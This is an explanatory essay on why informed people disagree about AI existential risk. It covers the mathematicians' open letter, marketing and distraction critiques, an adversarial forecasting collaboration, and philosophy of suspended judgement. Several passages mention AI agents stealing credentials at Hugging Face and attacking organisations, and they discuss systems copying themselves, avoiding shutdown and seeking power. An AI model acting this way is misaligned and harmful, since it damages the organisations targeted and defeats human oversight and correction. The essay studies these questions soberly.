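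Share prices give little support to the claim that the warnings are marketing. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the alarm, which would be a poor result for marketing. A defender of the claim could reply that the companies expect to gain later. But if both a fall and a rise in share prices count as signs of marketing, then by the likelihood test neither is evidence of it.

### Forty-two mathematicians

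A good test of the marketing claim is whether people with nothing to sell are alarmed too. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and says, "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies."

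Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, wrote that people often ask whether the danger is just company hype, and that mathematicians can see independently that they should be very worried. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). The letter later received another 500 endorsements, according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026).

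The signatories wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research problems. They had seen this part of the evidence themselves and could judge the mathematics without having to trust a company's announcement.

As Коваленко (2026) explains in a Ukrainian summary, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, the letter's signatories argue that AI's fast progress in mathematics is a reason to take seriously its risks in hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They ask the Royal Society to call the situation an emergency, but propose no particular regulation or moratorium. Their expertise covers only the mathematical part of this argument. Mathematics is also one of the subjects in which AI can most easily check its own work, so progress elsewhere could be slower.

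Mathematicians have an interest too. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett reports a declaration by Fields Medal winners about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. Someone who fears for their profession might want AI to slow down even if it threatened nobody's life. But that interest is very different from a company's interest in selling AI, so a marketing motive can't explain both groups' alarm.

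The letter also came eight days after Coxon's resignation, and it cites Amodei's call for slower development. The signatories were financially independent of the AI companies but had heard the companies' warnings. Their letter is therefore strong evidence that people who aren't selling AI are alarmed too, and good evidence of how well AI can do mathematics. It adds much less to what the public already knew about whether AI would turn on people.

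### Who gains from dismissing the danger

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should also discount the views of LeCun, who runs one too and isn't worried. The industry has no single interest here. A company may gain from sounding powerful, but also from politicians thinking its products need no regulation.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) looked for the interests behind dismissals of AI risk. He collected over 10,000 posts from X and sorted those from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult". Each line of attack became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, to political groups linked to the AI industry, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political work. President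 Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston admits that many groups warning about AI are also well funded, and that some of the loudest critics have no known ties to the industry. Because he searched for accounts that were already attacking safety advocates, we can't use his figures to estimate what share of all sceptics have a financial interest. His figures are a reason to discount large numbers of similar posts, which may come from a few connected organisations, but not a reason to discount Boudry's argument about evolution or Narayanan and Kapoor's about electricity.

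Marcus is better than most at judging a claim separately from the person who makes it. He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030, but also objects to what he calls lies about Coxon, including a thread that described Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and can testify to what people there think, but Marcus considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

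### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in November that doomsday hype was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, 2026). Ball thinks problems such as fraud, deepfakes and sexual images of children need urgent legislation instead.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has them, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

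| Claimed effect | Their main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | The success of ChatGPT explains the investment better |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Executives already had power, and many people outside the industry have joined the debate |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little sign of this, and companies respond to present scandals that hurt their brands |
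| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but readers can check their reasons without trusting them. Their third reply is much weaker now than when they published it in January 2025, because by September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were publicly discussing future dangers. But this doesn't show that the discussion reduced attention to present dangers.

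The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

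One result did suggest that existential warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

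Participants in the experiments read five headlines once, which is not like living through weeks of alarm. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention or which experts get a hearing. Although a person can worry about two things at once, a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some such trade-offs may exist. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing about existential risk.

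However, the total amount of news coverage about AI can grow. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI a month, of which 10 are about extinction. If a scare doubles the total and extinction's share rises to 40%, the number of articles about other AI topics still grows from 90 to 120. Something like this may have happened in September. Johnston cites polling suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year, but nobody has shown how that interest was divided between extinction and other AI topics.

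If someone proved that warnings about extinction crowd out work on fraud or deepfakes, people would have a reason to change how they talk about extinction, but extinction would be no less likely. Whether the attention is misplaced depends on how large the danger is, so critics can't show that the danger is small by calling the warnings a distraction.

### How arguments get selected

A belief can also spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. Ball quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society, who says posts like Coxon's get huge coverage because they tap into "our very primal fears". That helps explain why Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, but not why researchers who had studied the subject for years already agreed with it. Sceptics can be swayed in similar ways, since an idea that resembles science fiction is easy to dismiss without examining it.

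Who works on AI risk also affects which arguments get made. People who think the danger is negligible seldom spend their careers on it, and funders who care about AI risk mostly pay people who take it seriously. Such a community will find many reasons to worry and repeat the most striking ones. Grace has suggested that its members may make the mistake of treating any pressure towards disaster as irresistible just because it isn't zero.

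In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues noted that sceptics of AI risk had plenty of space in newspapers and opinion pieces, but that hardly any scholarly work developed their position rigorously. A reader would therefore have found detailed arguments for AI risk but only short remarks against it, even if the sceptics were right.

The likelihood test shows how much this might matter. Suppose that with an ordinary amount of searching, people would have an 80% chance of finding an argument as persuasive as the one you just read if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Reading it should then raise your credence that the danger is real from 10% to 31%. But if hundreds of clever people have searched for years, those chances might be 99% and 90%, and your credence should rise only to 11%.

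Selection can therefore take away most of an argument's force, but it doesn't turn the argument into evidence of safety. How much you should discount the argument depends on how well you can check it yourself. The discount can be much smaller if you have examined each premise, as Grace did, and read the argument's best critics. If you find it persuasive mainly because you can't think of a reply, you should discount it heavily, since perhaps nobody has been paid to look for one.

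Evidence is also harder to cherry-pick when it includes the cases in which nothing went wrong. A list of ten alarming incidents could come from twenty tests or from twenty million. The figures from AISI's July test are more useful because they include the runs in which the agents left outsiders alone.

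## Why careful people still disagree

Interests and the selection of arguments explain only some of the disagreement about AI risk. Some people have studied each other's arguments for weeks and remained far apart. The best evidence on why comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after an earlier tournament in which neither side changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

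### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

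The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median worried participant spent 31. Before the project, the sceptics read a series of essays arguing for concern, and most of the sceptics later questioned experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views, then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

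The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than many writers' idea of existential risk, because it excludes a future in which people live comfortably under permanent AI rule.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried participants |
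|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The last row shows that the two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

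Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their accounts of their opponents' views mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, in describing the worried group's position, had left out that group's first argument, which was that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

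It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether such projects had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often test their theories by running a study together, but nobody can test by experiment whether AI would cause human extinction.

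### What would change their minds

If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their views closer. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

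The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how little even this would settle:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
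| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Both thought the finding unlikely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by only about one point. It would shrink because Yael became less worried rather than because Blake became alarmed, and the alarming result would widen it. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. The agents of July 2026 did part of what the question describes when they stole credentials at Hugging Face, but the agents in AISI's test did not prevent a shutdown.

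Some popular topics would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group: American economic growth averaging 4%, the government requiring companies to test AI before deployment, and AI becoming a partisan issue. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic's estimate would have risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's would have fallen slightly. This helps to explain why the mathematical results of 2026 have not ended the argument.

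Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would not change in that case, but it would if superforecasters became more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for a good reason, though the pattern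 also looks like group loyalty.

### How far to trust the result

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025). The project's main limitation is that it studied 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It can show that well-informed people may continue to disagree widely, but not how a typical AI researcher, who might put the risk at 5%, would respond to the same eight-week project.

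The answers about cruxes are also fragile. One question described two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. In the version that people considered for an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the estimate before they imagined the events. Worried participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them that spring because of the political response.

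Wording caused problems too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong complained that one criterion for a crux was much harder to meet than the others, because it described work that would take a team of human engineers. Participants also considered each event separately, and nobody asked them about combinations. A single crux might close only 5% of the gap, while several surprises together might close much more.

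### The same fears in different centuries

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The institute, at a participant's suggestion, asked them about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
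| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%.)

The two groups agree partly because the list is broad. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the worried group's was 12%. Yet both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried group gave 88%.

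Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics is about how long it would take to get from AI that can do most mental work to AI that displaces humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date for that displacement was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

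### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

The collaboration studied people who already knew the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience to learn what ordinary AI researchers believe and know. Two-thirds were academics, and about a tenth worked on AI safety.

Their answers tended to form two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. But the division was not clean. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least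 20% must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give a system reasons to gain power, or had heard only the name. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the terms were generally more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

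Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The same correlation would appear if scepticism caused the unfamiliarity, because people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. A person's job could also explain both familiarity and concern, since safety researchers learn the terminology at work and many chose that work because they were worried.

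The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other (0.23²). People can also know the idea without knowing the term, since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though most did not know the name for the argument.

Field tested whether reading a short text would change people's opinions by randomly giving each participant one of four. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. None had a clear effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading, and a few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

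The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test of the idea that people are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and ended at 0.12%. But they had already rejected the arguments once, so the fact that they held firm doesn't show how researchers new to them would react. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some researchers give the danger little thought, but it cannot explain disagreement between people who have all done the reading. To find out how much unfamiliarity matters, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to several weeks of study and measure their views before and after.

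### Predictions more than values

People might know the same arguments and still disagree because they want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for such differences in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for the points where their reasoning first diverged.

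| Type of premise | Share of premises on existential risk | Share of the basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests spent much of their time discussing facts but disagreed about them comparatively little. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

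The method relies on a language model, which may supply an unstated premise that the speaker would reject. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. A deeper problem is that the study sorts premises into definitions, facts, forecasts, causes and values, and none of these categories naturally covers how much a person trusts an argument as a whole. Two guests could accept the same premises with the same confidence and still disagree about how much to trust a conclusion reached by that kind of argument. Rosenberg and colleagues found many such disagreements.

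### Different starting assumptions

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same credences and know each other's current credences and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting credences is doubtful in practice. The groups in the collaboration did not start with the same credences, and they did not trust each other's reasoning enough for each to know that the other was rational.

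Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Many sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would disappear within decades, while many worried participants thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

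Starting points this far apart are hard to overcome. The sceptics' final 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the worried group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To reach 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Five independent findings, each three times as likely if the danger is real, would be slightly more than enough. Eight weeks of discussion produced new arguments but hardly any new findings.

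### Which past cases count

Forecasters often take their starting assumptions from a reference class, the past cases they choose to compare AI with. Sceptics in the collaboration tended to compare AI with earlier technologies, which usually changed the world slowly. Worried participants tended to compare it with the arrival of a new species, because many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. A third comparison is with failed prophecies, as when Blake compared the worried group's scenarios with the fears that computers would fail in the year 2000.

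The example below uses invented counts to show how much the choice matters. It applies a simple rule that estimates the probability of disaster by adding one to the number of past disasters and dividing by the number of past cases plus two.

| AI is like... | Cases | Disasters | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a major new technology | 20 | 0 | 1/22, or 4.5% |
| a cleverer species arriving | 20 | 12 | 13/22, or 59% |
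| an event in a prophecy of doom | 200 | 0 | 1/202, or 0.5% |

The highest answer is about 120 times the lowest, even though all of them come from the same rule and the same knowledge of AI. People who agree on the class can still disagree about how to count it. Someone who includes 2,000 technologies instead of 20 gets 0.05%.

People who count past technologies or prophecies will always find that none has ended humanity, because otherwise nobody would be there to count. That record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, although people can still learn from smaller disasters and near misses. Some predicted disasters were also avoided because people acted on the warnings. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering largely because of an international treaty, so the warning about it should not count as a false alarm.

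As for the comparison with species, mammoths did not design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. Blake said that people dislike cockroaches but have never tried to kill them all. One worried participant lowered their estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Using the comparisons to ask questions is better than picking one and accepting its conclusion. The comparison with species depends on AI systems pursuing their own ends, and the comparison with technologies depends on people staying in control of how AI is used. Someone who can say which of these they expect, and why, no longer has to rely mainly on a comparison.

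### Who has to prove what

Two people could agree on every probability and still each think that the other side has failed to make its case, because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt, but a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe. Similarly, people tend to demand proof from those who say yes when the question is whether AI will kill everyone, and from the builders when the question is whether superintelligence is safe to build.

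A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that, given history, the burden of proof falls on people who worry about AI. Nobody had ever built a superintelligence, a cheap and easily copied technology that could kill over a million people, or a supply chain that could run without humans. People who expect this to change have to explain why, and that may be the reason they rely on long theoretical arguments. Another reader accepted this explanation but denied that it made the worried side's case any stronger. "This is not a sporting contest," the reader wrote, and a side earns no extra credit for defending a position that is hard to argue for.

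The second reader is right about that, but the historical record is less one-sided than the first suggests. No species has ever built something smarter than itself, so history has no examples of survival either. A burden of proof is also a rule for making decisions when the evidence is inconclusive, not evidence itself. Someone who finds the case for catastrophe unproven has a reason not to be confident of it, but still needs a reason to put the risk at one in a thousand rather than one in twenty.

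Several sceptics in the collaboration treated the two matters separately. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another believed governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

### How far to trust a long argument

The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics thought such arguments seldom match what happens. Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics.

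People can also disagree about how far to trust this kind of argument, without disputing any particular step or any specific claim about AI. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50% if the argument can be trusted and 0.1% otherwise. One thinks such arguments can be trusted half the time, and so puts the risk at about 25%. The other thinks they can be trusted one time in ten, and puts it at about 5%.

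But general distrust explains only part of the gap. To reach the sceptics' 0.12% through distrust alone, a person would have to think such arguments can be trusted only about once in 2,500 times. The sceptics also had specific reasons for their low figures, such as the difficulty of killing everyone by 2100 and the chance that people would respond well to early signs of danger.

People also differ on whether disaster or survival seems to need the long argument. A worried participant with the alias Teshi called the sceptics' approach "default-success" and the worried group's approach "default-failure". When the sceptics summarised their opponents' case, the one argument they left out was that survival needs many things to go right, so the groups may have understood each other least well on their main disagreement.

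One reader suggested checking whether people who worry about AI also trust long arguments on most other subjects. If they do, they have a general method, which may be right or wrong. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. A sceptic who accepts long arguments when they are reassuring but not when they are alarming may also be making an exception.

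### Why the arguments persuade so few people

The scientist Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks in 2023 to work out what he thought about the risk from superintelligence, but it took him several months. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he concludes that the risk is serious but doubts that his reasons will change anyone's mind.

Nielsen compares the debate with physics. As a teenager he thought it obviously wrong that time could pass at different rates for different observers, but he had to accept it because he could not explain many observed facts without it. Physicists did not divide into lasting camps over the question. On AI risk, he sees people change their minds about small things but rarely about big ones. When they do change their minds about something big, it is more often because their friends have changed than because of evidence. He thinks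 many choose a side by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest".

Nielsen first blamed poor work, but came to think the problem itself is extremely hard. If the arguments on both sides are weak, it is often sensible to keep your original view, though an outsider may mistake this for stubbornness. The problem also limits how good the arguments can be. Marcus wants someone to explain in detail how AI could kill every human, but anyone with a working method would be reckless to publish it.

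Nielsen was writing when there was little to observe. Three years later, Kapoor and Narayanan partly changed their views after agents had attacked real organisations. The sceptics in the collaboration likewise said that demonstrations would move them more than theory. The facts now constrain people's views on capability somewhat as they do in physics, but people can still keep the view they started with on whether future systems will have lasting goals of their own.

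## What it is to suspend judgement, and when it is reasonable

Some people study the arguments about AI risk and still do not take a side. A person suspends judgement on a claim when they have considered it and neither believe nor disbelieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) treats this as a third attitude, alongside belief and disbelief.

Other states of mind are easy to mistake for suspended judgement. Suppose somebody asks six people whether AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, where "likely" means a chance above 50%.

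| Person | Answer | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "I've never thought about it." | No attitude to the question |
| Ben | "I started reading about it, but then my boiler broke." | Dropped the question |
| Chloe | "No, the chance is about 1%." | Disbelief |
| Dev | "The chance is exactly 50%." | A precise credence |
| Elif | "No, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%." | Disbelief, with a range of credences |
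| Farid | "I've been through both cases and I can't say." | Suspension |

### More than the lack of a belief

Ana and Ben have no belief either way, but neither has suspended judgement. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, yet it would be absurd to call them agnostic. Thinking about the question isn't enough either. In one of her examples, a man begins to wonder whether Friedman's mother once served on the jury in a bank robbery trial, but the plumber interrupts him and he forgets about it. To suspend judgement, he would have had to reach a position, for example by noticing that he had no evidence and settling on "I can't tell".

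Deliberately avoiding a belief is also different from suspending judgement. Friedman imagines a person so afraid of spiders that they refuse to form any opinion about spiders' eyesight. Similarly, somebody who changes the subject whenever extinction comes up, because they find it unbearable, has no view about whether the evidence settles the matter.

Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a kind of settled indecision. It doesn't require finding both sides equally convincing. Farid may think one side has a somewhat better case and still not have decided that it is right.

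Suspension can also outlast the reasons for it. In another of Friedman's examples, a person is agnostic about life on Mars because there is no way to find out, and then NASA announces a test. The person loses that reason but doesn't immediately stop being agnostic. Similarly, someone may have suspended judgement about AI risk in 2022 because they thought nobody could tell whether AI would ever do original research. That reason no longer holds, and although they may still be right to suspend judgement, they need a different one, such as doubt about what goals future systems will have.

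### Why 50% is not neutral

Dev has no opinion about whether the catastrophe will happen, but he definitely thinks its probability is 50%. That is ten times the median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so it is not a neutral position.

*Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) describes a view on which belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspension is any precise credence in between. On this view, Chloe would be suspending judgement at 1%, as would nearly everyone who has published a p(doom). In *Being Neutral*, McGrath uses "agnosticism" more narrowly, for confidence too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Dev is agnostic in this sense about whether the catastrophe will happen.

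A credence also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another comes from a box of trick coins and has never been tossed. You might give each a 50% chance of heads. If both then come up heads ten times in a row, the add-one rule used earlier for past disasters gives a 50.5% chance of heads for the first coin (511/1,012) and 92% for the second (11/12). Dev's figure could have a lot of evidence behind it, as with the first coin, or very little, as with the second. If he would abandon it after one good article, he knows much less than its precision suggests.

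### What a range leaves open

Elif thinks the evidence doesn't single out one number. Whether she has suspended judgement depends on the question. She denies that a catastrophe is more likely than not, because her whole range is below 50%, and she accepts that the risk is above 0.5%. But she suspends judgement on whether it is above 10%.

New evidence can move her from disbelief to suspended judgement. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 would shift her range to about 3–56%. That includes 50%, so she would no longer have grounds to deny that a catastrophe is likely.

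A range can be too wide to be useful. "Somewhere between 0% and 100%" is true of every risk. Elif's range is informative because it rules out 0.01% and 90%, and she should be able to explain why.

### Putting off an answer

McGrath understands suspending judgement as putting it off, either until later or until some condition is met. This helps separate good reasons for waiting from good reasons for middling confidence. In one of his examples, a doctor orders a test on discolorations on your skin. You have had similar spots before, and they were always harmless. The coming result is a good reason to wait before making up your mind, but it isn't a reason to move your confidence towards 50%. You can still think the spots are probably harmless.

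Someone might likewise wait until the end of 2027 to see whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives, as the AI Futures Project expects. Waiting doesn't give a person whose estimate is 3% a reason to raise it to 50% in the meantime, or a person whose estimate is 90% a reason to lower it.

Putting off judgement makes sense only if better evidence is coming. McGrath also imagines a person reading the only record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, minutes before an official destroys it. That person has no reason to put off judgement, though if the record leaves the probability at 50%, they may remain unsure. We will probably learn how capable AI becomes by waiting, but we may not learn whether a highly capable system would try to take over until one does. Waiting until we know is therefore a poor policy on that part of the question.

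People can also wait for bad reasons. McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgement on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes. An employee of an AI company who never gets round to deciding whether its product is dangerous might be doing the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether suspending judgement involves wanting an answer. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, compares it to curiosity. A curious person wants to know, but may do nothing about it for years. She also argues that suspension is directed at a question rather than at a list of possible answers, since you can suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of without knowing every substance it could contain. Farid can therefore suspend judgement about what a superintelligence would do without being able to list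 the possibilities. *Friedman on suspended judgment* gives a stricter definition, which requires an intention to reach a verdict. By that definition, someone who has decided that nobody will ever be able to tell is not suspending judgement, because they have given up on the question.

### Disagreement between equals

Farid's main reason for suspending judgement may be that well-informed people disagree. Philosophers usually discuss such disagreement by imagining epistemic peers. Thomas Kelly defines peers on a question as people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and are equals in virtues such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness.

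According to the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out David Christensen's example of friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out that each person owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Neither of you is drunk or tired, and neither has checked the sum twice. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely. You can't dismiss your friend's answer just because it differs from yours, since your friend could dismiss yours for the same reason.

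In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the view with the example of a horse race. You are confident that Horse A won, and a friend you consider an equally good judge is confident that Horse B did. If it were reasonable for you to stay 70% confident, the disagreement alone would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. After ten such disagreements, you would expect to have been right about seven times, without having checked any of the results. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes that you should consider yourselves equally likely to be right.

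The equal weight view doesn't always lead to suspension. It does when one peer believes a claim and the other disbelieves it. But the two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with median credences of 0.12% and 20%, which average about 10%. If they instead multiplied their odds, 1/832 and 1/4, and took the square root, they would get odds equivalent to about 1.7%. Both results are well below 50%, so the groups would still agree that a catastrophe by 2100 is unlikely. They would have trouble deciding whether the risk is nearer 2% or 10%.

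Farid could suspend judgement on whether a catastrophe is likely if he also counted people at the other extreme as peers. The plain average of 1% and 95% is 48%, which is close to even, though averaging the odds gives 30%. His answer depends partly on whom he includes and how he combines their views, and he can't work out either from the instruction to give everyone equal weight.

### Standing by your own reading

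In 2005 Kelly argued that a peer's disagreement may give you no reason to change your mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he separated three claims. Applied to AI, they might be:

1. Advanced AI is likely to seek power.
2. The July 2026 incidents are good evidence that it is.
3. A competent peer believes that it is because of those incidents.

Kelly accepts that the third claim supports the second, but denies that it supports the first. The peer's belief is a response to the incidents, so someone who counts both counts the same evidence twice. On this view, what you should believe depends on what the evidence really supports. If you read it correctly and your peer did not, you may keep your view and your peer should adopt it.

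In the restaurant example, your friend's answer of $45 gives you no new information about the prices, but it does suggest that one of you has made a mistake. Similarly, a colleague's reading of the July incidents adds no new incident, but it may show that you overlooked an innocent explanation or accepted one too quickly.

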